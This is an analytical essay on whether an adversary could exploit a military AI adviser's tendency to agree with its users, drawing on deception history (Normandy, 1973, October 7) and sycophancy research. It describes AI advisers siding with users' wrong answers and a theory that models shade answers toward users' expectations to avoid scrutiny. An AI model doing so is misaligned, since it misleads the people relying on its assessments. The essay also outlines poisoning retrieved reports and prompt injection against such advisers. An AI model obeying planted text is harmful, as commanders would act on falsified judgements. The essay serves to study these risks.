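# Could an enemy use an AI adviser's agreeableness to confirm a false belief?

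## The question and the terms it uses

A military staff expects the enemy to attack at a river crossing in the north, but the enemy is preparing to cross in the south. An officer asks the staff's AI system where the attack will come. The system searches the week's reports, but the enemy wrote some of them or staged the events described in others. The system answers that the staff is right to expect the attack in the north.

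Military staffs found ways to confirm their own false beliefs long before they had computers. Deceivers often encouraged this by following Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it. An AI adviser adds a known bias, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to side with the person asking. An opponent who can shape what the system reads might be able to use that tendency to strengthen a false belief. The question is whether that would work, and whether it would work better than deceiving the same staff without the AI.

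### Beliefs, biases and deception

A deception operation is a planned effort to make an opponent believe something false and act on it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), a US doctrine manual, the targets are the adversary's decision makers, and the aim is to get "specific actions (or inactions)" from them that help the friendly mission. Marine Corps planners start from what they want the adversary to see and what they want it to think as a result, according to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024). An AI adviser would help the adversary interpret what it sees, and so affect what it thinks.

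A prior belief is what a person or organisation thinks is true before new information arrives. Older texts call it a "preconception". There is nothing wrong with having one. The staff at the river, for example, may have excellent reasons to expect an attack in the north. The problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and trust information that fits a prior belief.

Confirmation bias is a human failing, while sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to side with its user's stated or implied view more than the evidence warrants. A model that agrees, on good evidence, with a user who is right is not being sycophantic. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a system that plays down its estimate of civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Military writers have begun to worry about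 sycophancy, and Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) likens the chatbot to a "yes man" on call for senior officers.

Decision-support AI sorts information, assesses a situation or recommends actions for a person who, at least formally, makes the decision. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask such a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from civilians nearby, and returns a ranked list with sources and confidence levels. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target gets ready to move, the analyst asks again and gets a revised plan with a new estimate of the harm to civilians. A human approves the strike, but the system has already determined which options the human is choosing from.

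An agreeable AI adviser has more room to favor its user's belief on some questions than on others. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. CSET's example of a question whose uncertainty no system can remove is "What will the enemy do?", which is what the staff at the river is asking.

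### How a language-model adviser produces an assessment

A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers turn it into an adviser by adding other software around it. When an officer types a question, this software searches a store of documents for passages that seem relevant. This step, called retrieval, lets the model base its answer on material that was not in its training data. The software then combines the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved passages into one long text, called the prompt. The assessment the officer reads is the model's continuation of the prompt.

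The user's question conveys their prior belief to the adviser. "Where will the attack come?" conveys little of it, while "Does the build-up in the north confirm our assessment?" conveys nearly all of it. The wording can also affect which documents the adviser retrieves, since retrieval looks for documents that resemble what the user typed. Earlier turns of the conversation can do the same.

Outsiders' material reaches the AI adviser in two ways. The first is training, when developers build the model from huge collections of text, much of it from the open internet, long before the officer asks anything. The second is retrieval, when the system responds to a question by pulling in news stories, social media posts, translated broadcasts or reports from the field. CSET lists deception among the things that skew the data behind military decision support, along with uneven sensor coverage and the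 distortions of social media.

Data poisoning means placing false or harmful material in the data a model is trained on or in the documents it retrieves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the term only for training data. Under the wider definition, a forged report, which is an old method of deception, counts as data poisoning once a system retrieves it.

A prompt injection is text in material an AI system reads that the system wrongly treats as an instruction. Unlike a forged report, which changes the evidence, it changes what the system does with the evidence. The weakness arises because the model receives instructions and data together in one long prompt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". The centre also thinks a complete fix may never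 come, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

The officer's expectation and the enemy's planted report are in the same prompt. Nothing in the model's basic design makes it assess the report before taking the officer's opinion into account.

### What officials have confirmed

American officials have said the most in public, mostly about Palantir's Maven Smart System. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000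 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for its operational command. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by the alliance's communications agency (NCIA), lists large language models among the system's components. About a year later, the officer in charge said his team had connected 15 other systems to it, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). France has been testing its own alternative, Arcadia.

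It is much less clear how much of a Maven assessment comes from a language model. Klare writes that Palantir's system incorporated Anthropic's model Claude in late 2024, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways say only that it "reportedly" did. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), the admiral commanding the Iran campaign confirmed that AI tools sift data for his staff and that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot, but he named no systems. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Klare reports that OpenAI is among the firms the Pentagon recruited to replace it.

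The Pentagon's general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, runs on language models. In August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that it offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. The ChatGPT version is officially for planning, policy, logistics and administration. More than 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The release also announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, where it is meant to support "data synthesis" and decision-making. These agreements don't show that staff rely on the AI's output.

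Intelligence agencies come closer to the case at the river, because their tools read text that outsiders write. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US agencies were using a CIA system called Osiris, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Osiris writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions through a chatbot. The Aspen Institute (2024) noted that some of this material has already been processed by AI, so an analyst may be reading an AI summary of AI output. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also described planned AI "coworkers" that he said would help to draft key judgements but not do the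 analysts' thinking.

DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* (2025) describes a small, plain example. A Marine unit that spent much of 2024 in the Pacific used generative AI to summarise situation reports. It also used a commercial AI tool to collect every mention of the unit in foreign media, and officers gave their commanders the resulting summary about every two weeks. Foreigners wrote the text behind that summary, but nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with it.

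The evidence for China is indirect. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, based its report *Artificial Eyes* on patents, procurement records and military journals. The company judged that the Chinese military has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work and is likely concerned about foreign services using fake content to mislead its analysts.

Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reports that in November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in US Army intelligence, praised AI for recognising targets but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". He acknowledged that AI speeds up research and searching. If he is right, most of the uses officials have confirmed involve gathering, condensing and ranking information, and a system that tells a staff where the enemy will attack goes beyond them.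 The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a summary can mislead through what it puts first, and an officer with a chatbot can ask it for a judgement whatever its official purpose.

### Four links

For an opponent to turn an AI adviser's agreeableness to use, four things must all hold:

1. The opponent knows or guesses what the staff believes.
2. The opponent can get material into what the system reads.
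3. The system presents that material as stronger support for the belief than it is.
4. The user relies on the answer.

If any one fails, the AI has contributed nothing to the deception. The probability of the whole is therefore a product, with each link taken on the condition that the earlier ones held:

P(all four) = P(belief known) × P(material gets in) × P(support overstated) × P(user relies)

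Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four links held four times in five. The whole chain would hold only about two times in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so it would be more likely to fail than to hold even though each link is likely to hold.

The links do tend to strengthen together, though. When the whole staff holds a belief firmly, it is easier for an outsider to guess, and it is more likely to influence how they word the question and to make them welcome an answer that agrees with it. An average over all beliefs would therefore understate the danger for the most firmly held ones.

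The user's reliance on the adviser can involve automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat it separately from confirmation bias. In the river case, both would incline the staff to accept the answer, because it comes from a machine and is the one they expected.

An enemy could benefit from an AI adviser's sycophancy without knowing that an AI is involved. Reports planted for human readers will reach the software if it reads what those people used to read. Exploiting the sycophancy requires more than benefiting from it by luck.

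### Two problems that look similar

An enemy can also fool an image recogniser, for instance by using decoys or paint to make it mislabel a vehicle. The software makes that mistake whatever the operator believes, whereas in the river case the staff's belief helps produce the wrong answer.

In this case, the enemy would be exploiting a fault the AI already has, its tendency to agree with its user. The question does not cover an AI that deceives its user to pursue some aim of its own, or because someone has tampered with it so that it misbehaves on a hidden trigger. The model at the river may be an unaltered commercial product with no aim of its own. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list an adversary's manipulation separately from sycophancy, which they treat as a fault that can appear with no adversary present, but this case involves both.

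### Compared with what?

Showing that a staff with an AI adviser can be deceived proves very little, because staffs without one can be deceived too. Every later claim has to meet a comparison: does the AI make the deception more likely to succeed than it would be against human analysts alone? With the same staff and the same planted reports in both cases, the quantity of interest is

P(deception succeeds, analysts with AI) − P(deception succeeds, analysts alone)

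The risk is already considerable with human advisers. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former US defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone else keeps stealing pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle. Commanders also depended on other people's interpretations before AI. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as decision makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to a service. Human delegates also shade their reports to please their superiors.

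The difference could even be negative. A system that reads everything may turn up the one report from the south that a tired analyst would have skipped. Chinese military researchers whose work Recorded Future reviewed argued that generative AI could help analysts avoid cognitive biases by generating other scenarios and checking their conclusions. The same system could mislead analysts at other times. CSET warns that language models can state wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations.

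Showing that sycophancy caused an error requires a further test, because a model that repeats a convincing forgery may have failed to detect it, as a person might. A researcher has to keep the documents fixed, change only what the user appears to believe, and see whether the model's assessment changes.

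## Historical deceptions that confirmed what the target believed

An army planning an attack often has one obviously good place to make it, which both sides can identify from the terrain, supplies and balance of forces. If the enemy expects the attack there, the planners can either attack there and try to convince the enemy that it will come elsewhere, or encourage the expectation and attack elsewhere. Magruder's principle favours the second option. It is the first of ten maxims in the US Army's *FM 90-2*, a 1980s manual on battlefield deception, which tells planners to look for ways of using the enemy's beliefs before trying to change them.

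### Why a belief is easier to confirm than to change

The best-known explanation is psychological. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, applied laboratory research on perception and judgement to military deception. He thought that expectations distort perception most when evidence is ambiguous, when it arrives piece by piece, and when superiors press for an early judgement, and that intelligence work combines all three conditions.

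People need more and clearer information to recognise something unexpected than something expected. A staff that expects an attack sees a column of lorries as preparation for it, while a staff that doesn't sees routine supply. First impressions also last. Heuer cites an experiment in which people who had first seen a blurred image had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. Analysts usually start on a problem when the evidence is least clear, so they can end up less able to see the truth than someone who comes to it late.

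A false belief can also survive because the evidence against it arrives piecemeal. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, US intelligence agencies reviewed their performance before it. Analysts admitted that they had worked from each day's reports, hastily comparing them with the previous day's. No single report was enough to change anyone's mind, and nobody systematically weighed the reports together.

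Some arithmetic makes the cost clearer. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a belief is true than if it is false. Independent reports multiply the odds on the belief:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff at the river puts the odds of a southern attack at 1 to 20. Ten independent reports then arrive, each 1.5 times as likely if the attack is coming in the south as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds by about 58 (1.5¹⁰), to almost 3 to 1. An analyst who dismisses each report individually as unremarkable will still put the odds at 1 to 20 after the tenth. An AI system that read all ten together could in principle avoid this mistake, but one that wrote a fresh summary every morning might repeat it.

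One weak report should not overturn a well-founded belief, but problems arise when the belief affects how the staff reads the report. Heuer observed that people tend to ask whether evidence fits what they already think, and forget that it may fit the alternatives just as well. Evidence that fits every explanation equally feels like confirmation, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it should not change the belief.

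When analysts do notice contrary evidence, they can usually explain it away. In Heuer's most extreme example, British intelligence controlled a number of German agents during the Second World War and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. However blatantly the man behaved, the Germans refused to believe he had changed sides. Heuer concluded that a deception that confirms an existing belief can survive leaks that would ruin other plans, because the target will find an innocent explanation for them.

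People can keep a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was false. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their performance. Participants went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after the psychologists told them the scores were false. An intelligence officer who learns that a source was working for the enemy may likewise keep the beliefs formed from that source's reports.

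Suspicion protects less than it seems to, because an analyst who distrusts all the evidence has to rely more on what he already believed. He will tend to dismiss the reports that contradict his beliefs as enemy plants, and in this kind of deception those are the true ones. The historian Barton Whaley, whose research Heuer used, found ten cases in which an army's detailed plans reached its enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. The US Army manual describes one case of each mistake. Early in the Second World War, Belgian police captured real German plans for invading Belgium and Holland from officers whose aircraft had got lost, but the authorities thought the plans were a trick. In North Africa, the British let the Germans capture a false map showing which ground was good for vehicles, and the Germans followed it onto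 bad ground.

Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and Heuer conceded that it is difficult to show that these tendencies were the main cause of any particular historical mistake. Experienced analysts on training courses recognised the findings when he discussed them, and he repeated several of the experiments informally in class. He offered his remedies as suggestions, chiefly testing rival explanations and having a staff dedicated to spotting deception.

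### Normandy, 1944

In the spring of 1944 the Germans expected an Allied invasion of France. Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers thought it would most likely come in the Pas de Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest. The Allies knew this from Ultra, the intelligence that British codebreakers produced by reading German messages. The Allies chose to land in Normandy and built their cover story on what the Germans already believed.

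*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) explains that the parts of the deception worked in different ways. Under the overall plan, Bodyguard, the Allies created doubt by threatening landings in Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, so that Germany would hesitate to move troops from those places to the Channel coast. Not every threat was convincing, but together they gave the German command more possibilities to guard against.

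Fortitude South, the part of the deception aimed at Calais, was meant to make the Germans certain that the main invasion would come there. The Allies simulated a build-up of troops in south-east England and supported it with agents' reports, rumours and bombing raids. Much of the supposed force belonged to an army group that existed mainly on paper but had a real and famous commander, General George Patton. According to the cover story, any landing in Normandy would only precede a much larger one at Calais.

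The story was unusually durable because it already included a landing in Normandy, which should have been strong evidence against the German belief. When Allied troops came ashore on 6 June, a German officer who believed in the Calais invasion could take the landing as the first step he had been told to expect. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks, waiting for an invasion that the Allies never intended to make.

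Even so, the Germans were never certain. Hitler and most of his generals kept considering other sites along the Channel, and they spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way from total confusion to total misdirection. Prudent commanders seldom rely entirely on one expectation, so a deception can succeed by keeping a few divisions in the wrong place for long enough.

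In 1941 Stalin believed Germany would never attack the Soviet Union without first issuing an ultimatum. The Germans could not hide their troops on his border, so they passed the build-up off as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Whaley concluded that expecting an ultimatum left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

Neither case shows what would have happened without the deception. Hitler thought Calais was the likely landing site before the Allies encouraged him to, and he might have kept troops there anyway, though perhaps not for six weeks after the Normandy landings.

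### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked in October 1973. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed a set of assumptions that Israelis came to call the *conceptzia*, or "concept". According to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025), Israel accepted that Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967, but thought Egypt would need at least a decade to become capable of war. In Heuer's narrower version, Israel assumed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. He adds that such assumptions are usually long-held and rest on a large body of evidence, which helps explain why a few alarming reports don't dislodge them.

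Egypt's planned deception was comparatively simple. Its army held exercises along the Suez Canal that made its preparations look innocent. Days before the attack, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that the exercises were a cover for an all-out assault. He was right, but his reports did not change the official assessment.

An exercise is good cover for an attack because it produces much the same evidence. Troops, vehicles and bridging equipment near the canal would normally be a strong sign of war. Once observers know an exercise is under way, these signs are nearly as likely without a war as with one, so their likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The Israelis were therefore partly right to discount them. But the concept also gave them a reason to accept the exercise as the explanation and stop looking for evidence that could distinguish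 it from preparations for an attack.

Israel had developed the concept itself, so Egypt didn't have to persuade anyone that it was too weak to fight. Egypt's exercises would have been much less effective against a staff that thought an attack likely. In this sense the Israelis deceived themselves, and Egypt took advantage of it.

The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi compared the 1973 attack on Israel with four other surprises: Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's entry into the Korean War and its attack on India in 1962. He found that all five victims had specific signs of attack but discounted them because they conflicted with a broader assumption. He therefore wanted analysts to give such signs more weight. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had left out the occasions when analysts rightly dismissed alarming signs as bluff or manoeuvres. Those occasions are rarely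 written about because no attack followed.

Israeli intelligence made the opposite error in November 1977. When Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he would visit Jerusalem, its analysts judged that he was most likely covering preparations for another attack, but the visit was genuine.

### Israel, 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the 1973 war, Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The Israeli military gave its first official account in February 2025, though it released only a summary of its report. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes the central finding, which closely matches Magruder's principle: the military had assumed that Hamas was neither interested in nor preparing for a large-scale war, and Hamas had "systematically employed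 deception tactics that reinforced this perception".

Israeli military investigators concluded that Hamas had revived protests at the border fence in the month before the attack as a deliberate deception, according to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. Complete quiet followed in the last 24 hours, and intelligence did not flag it as suspicious. Ynetnews' *'Got to give it to Hamas'* reports that the investigators also found Hamas had used humanitarian gestures to mislead Israel. Herzi Halevi, who commanded the Israeli military on the day of the attack, told residents of one of the attacked communities that he had to "acknowledge Hamas for the deception they pulled on us".

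Israel's signals intelligence corps, Unit 8200, listened to communications throughout Gaza, and Hamas knew it. Jones and Pinfold think that Hamas members "likely" used the monitored lines to say what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. If so, Israel's analysts received the deception through their own country's surveillance. Jones and Pinfold infer this from what Hamas knew and what Israel came to believe, and they don't present an intercepted call that Hamas staged.

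Parts of the failure did not depend on deception by Hamas. The military's investigators described Israel's beliefs about Gaza as "rooted and deep" and found that over the years nobody had made a meaningful attempt to question them, according to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. After a round of fighting in May 2021, Israel believed it had deterred Hamas and mistakenly thought it had dealt with the group's tunnels. The inquiry also found that Israel's researchers and intelligence gatherers knew less than they once had about the enemy's language, religion and history, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

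Jones and Pinfold put more of the blame on politics. In their account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to manage the conflict with the Palestinians and was content to leave a contained Hamas in charge of Gaza, while the intelligence agencies deferred to the assumptions behind that policy. Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy. Senior officers held similar views, though. In 2019 Halevi, then the general responsible for the Gaza front, said that Hamas had moved towards "an arrangement and calm".

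Israel had plenty of evidence against what it believed. Almost a year before the attack, its officials obtained a Hamas invasion plan, which Israelis called Jericho Walls, and dismissed it as an aspiration. During 2023, young conscripts who watched Gaza through surveillance cameras reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on model tanks and border posts. One of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual training near the barrier. Senior intelligence officers decided that the training was meant to keep up the fighters' skills and morale. Hamas had trained in plain view, and Israeli intelligence came up with the innocent explanation itself, much as the Germans had done for the agent whom the British tried to expose.

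A warning from the night before the attack shows how hard it can be to separate bias from reasonable judgement. Israel's internal security service, Shin Bet, noticed that a number of SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Its agents discounted this because a similar number had become active at the same time the year before and no attack had followed, according to Michigan Public (2025). The earlier episode did weaken the evidence. By 4:30 a.m. the head of the service was worried enough to brief his deputies and send a team south, but the team was far too small.

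Knowing about the danger wasn't enough to prevent the mistake either. Ynetnews reports that Yaron Finkelman, the general then in charge of the Gaza front, had warned about Hamas's deception tactics. In a telephone assessment at 3 a.m. on the day of the attack, he repeated the two mistaken assumptions he had warned against. Heuer reported that biases commonly persist in experiments even after researchers explain them to the participants and ask them to compensate.

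#### What technical surveillance contributed

Investigators and scholars often cite Israel's reliance on technology when explaining October 7. Major General Roni Numa, whom the military asked to investigate the failures, blames it for the intelligence disaster, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the findings of the military's investigation. It notes that the Agranat Commission had reached three of the other findings about the 1973 war, but not this one. But Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, counts confidence in technology over cultural understanding among the patterns that recurred from 1973.

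Cameras recorded the training, and the SIM cards set off an alert. The problem was what Israel expected its equipment to reveal. Intercepts and images are good at showing what an enemy has and where it is. Jones and Pinfold argue that newer tools such as phone hacking seemed to show what the enemy intended as well, which made human sources look less necessary. (How many agents Israel had inside Gaza is not publicly known.) Two former senior officers told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning". Confidence in the border defences also made it easier to send troops elsewhere. On the eve of the attack, 32 battalions were in the West Bank and two were around Gaza.

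Heuer wrote in 1981 that better technical collection had helped American intelligence answer narrow factual questions but had done little to improve its estimates of intentions. Experiments also suggested that extra information generally makes analysts more confident but not more accurate, because they interpret it to fit what they already believe.

Unit 8200 was using AI by 2023, but Jones and Pinfold treat it as part of the surveillance apparatus. They do not describe an AI system advising a commander that Hamas was deterred. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when a deceiver knows which channels the target trusts, but it is not direct evidence about sycophancy.

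The balance between Hamas's deception and Israel's self-deception remains uncertain, partly because of who has done the investigating. A military that examines its own defeat has some reason to stress the enemy's cunning, and politicians have some reason to stress the military's mistakes. Three years after the attack Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry, and critics of the government feared lost evidence and confused testimony, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

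### Counting the cases

Famous examples can support almost any maxim, so the statistics matter. Whaley's first study covered 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Heuer reports that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it and that 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. No deceiver in the study had perfect security, and there was always some warning.

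Whaley later enlarged the collection to 232 military engagements from 1914 to 1973, and in 1980 a CIA research staff used it to test several maxims, Magruder's principle among them. The collection included 131 deceptions. The staff sorted them by whether the deceiver had keyed the plan to something the enemy already believed, and by whether surprise followed:

| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Share with surprise |
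|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed to the enemy's beliefs | 106 | 4 | 110 | 96% |
| Not keyed | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |
| All deceptions | 123 | 8 | 131 | 94% |

The 110 deceptions keyed to what the target believed are 84% of the total, which is evidence that planners liked the method. The evidence that it worked better comes from comparing the rows of the table.

The CIA staff applied a chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers with those expected if keying made no difference. The test becomes unreliable when an expected number is very small, and a common rule of thumb is that each should be at least five. The expected number of failures among the 21 deceptions that were not keyed is only 21 × 8 / 131, or about 1.3. The difference is still statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which avoids this problem by calculating the probabilities directly. If the eight failures had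 fallen at random among the 131 deceptions, four or more would have been among the 21 that were not keyed about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

It doesn't survive by much. Had the researchers counted just one of those four failures as a surprise, p would have risen to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With battles as messy as these, one case is easy to dispute. The German operations of 1941 are a good example. Daniel and colleagues present the deception of Stalin as a striking success, while the US Army manual lists Germany's pretended invasion of England, which was supposed to cover the same build-up, among its failures. (The Germans had assembled five landing barges and ten fishing smacks to carry the assault force.)

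How the cases were collected is a bigger problem than the choice of test. The sample was partly one of convenience, and historians are less likely to hear about failed deceptions, because the target may never have noticed them and the deceiver has little reason to publicize them. If the missing failures were spread evenly between the two groups, the success rates would be too high but the comparison might hold. If they were all deceptions keyed to the target's beliefs, about 21 would be enough to erase the difference. There is no way to know how many failures are missing.

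Hindsight may also have affected the sorting. Someone who knows that an army was surprised will look for the belief that misled it, and will usually find one, but has less reason to look when a deception failed. This could make keying and surprise appear linked even if they weren't, and the published totals can't rule that out.

Daniel and Herbig distinguish what the target believes, what it does as a result, and whether the deceiver benefits, and they argue that the last should decide whether a deception succeeded. Surprise is therefore an imperfect measure of success, because a surprised army can still win.

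Taken at face value, the table modestly supports Magruder's principle and more strongly supports the view that deception usually works, since surprise followed four times in five even when the deception was not keyed to the target's beliefs. By the same figures, human staffs were already surprised in 96% of keyed deceptions, so a sycophantic AI adviser could raise that rate by at most four percentage points. The true rate is probably lower, for the reasons above, which leaves an adviser more room both to make things worse and to help.

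### Doctrine, and knowing what the target believes

American doctrine adopted the CIA's maxims almost word for word. The US Army manual repeats the figure of 110 out of 131 and concludes that surprise is more likely when a deception is designed to fit the enemy's preconceptions. It does not mention small expected numbers or unrecorded failures. Its figures come from the same research, so the manual is not a second source of evidence.

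Some of the manual's figures are also inconsistent. For deceptions that included false alarms, it gives a surprise rate of 92% and, shortly afterwards, 100% in 23 cases. For deceptions without false alarms, it gives 67%. But if 23 of the 131 deceptions had included false alarms and all had achieved surprise, the remaining 108 would have achieved it 100 times, or 93% of the time. At least one of the manual's figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

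The idea behind the false alarms is sound enough, and it complements Magruder's principle. If the target has no convenient belief, a deceiver can create one by repetition. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest under cover of radar jamming. The jamming would normally have alerted the British, but the Germans had been jamming their stations at the same time every day, and the operators had come to blame the atmosphere.

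Like Daniel and Herbig, the Army distinguishes deceptions that confuse an enemy from those that mislead him. Those that mislead are meant to make him, in the manual's words, "very certain, very determined, and completely wrong". All this advice concerns human limitations, such as drawing large conclusions from a few cases or missing gradual change. Armed forces began writing about deceiving machines only more recently.

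Another maxim is that accurate feedback makes success more likely. A deceiver needs to know what the target believes before choosing a story, and afterwards whether anybody has noticed it. Ultra gave the Allies both kinds of knowledge in 1944. One of their invented threats was an invasion of Norway, and when the intercepts showed no major movement of German troops out of the country, the planners in London took this as proof that the deception was working. The Army manual calls their conclusion completely wrong, because Hitler was keeping the troops there for his own reasons and regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny". Daniel and colleagues, however, credit the multiple threats with helping to hold German forces in Norway. Historians with access to both sides' records disagree about this, so an opponent trying to learn whether a deception has worked on a modern staff will often be guessing.

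Poor feedback does less harm to a deceiver who is confirming a belief. Heuer pointed out that targets miss many of the clues meant for them and give weight to things the deceiver thinks trivial. These misunderstandings can be critical when the deceiver is trying to change the target's mind, but there is a large margin for error when the aim is to reinforce what the target already thinks.

Few deceivers will have intelligence as good as Ultra, but they may not need it to learn what a government believes, because a government that acts on a belief also reveals it. Israel allowed money from Qatar to reach Gaza and tolerated Hamas's rule there, so Hamas could have worked out, without intercepting any messages, that Israel thought Hamas was contained.

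## Tests of whether AI models side with their users

Users can reveal a belief just by asking a question, and researchers can measure whether an AI system's answer moves towards that belief. They ask a question neutrally, then again with a user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes.

### Counting changed answers

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven small open models from different families. They used MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence in which the user said they believed one of the wrong answers. On average the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

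Those figures overstate how many answers the opinion changed. A model that ignored the user and guessed among four options would still match the user's wrong answer a quarter of the time. A stricter test starts from the questions a model gets right when nobody has offered an opinion:

sycophancy rate = right answers that switch to the user's wrong answer ÷ all right answers

The measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on how it is defined. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an earlier test on medical and mathematical questions that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

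Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network agreement with the user arises. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers worked out which answer the model would give if it stopped at each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, neither the correct answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the user's answer moved ahead if the question included the user's opinion; otherwise the correct answer did. A larger change in the model's internal activity followed, peaking around layer 23. Altering the activity at the critical layers reduced the sycophancy, which is evidence that these layers help cause it.

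The researchers describe this as user opinion overriding learned knowledge, but their measurements suggest something slightly different. When a user's opinion was present, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. A sycophantic adviser may therefore not be withholding a truth it has worked out.

### Why training might reward agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. The leading explanation of sycophancy is that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training rewards agreement.

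In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that sycophancy grew with model size and appeared under different kinds of training. Sharma and colleagues examined the preference data in 2023 and found that it favoured agreement over accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model uncritically agreeable. According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), the company partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

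The same paper offers a mathematical theory in which a model can gain from siding with users even if they don't enjoy agreement. In the theory, users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, so they are less likely to catch an error that is close to what they already thought. A model that gains from appearing reliable therefore does best by shading its answers towards the user's expectations. Under other conditions, the theory predicts that a model that is less reliable than advertised will exaggerate, moving its answers away from what the user expected. A staff that scrutinises only the assessments it dislikes would create the first incentive, to shade answers towards what it expects.

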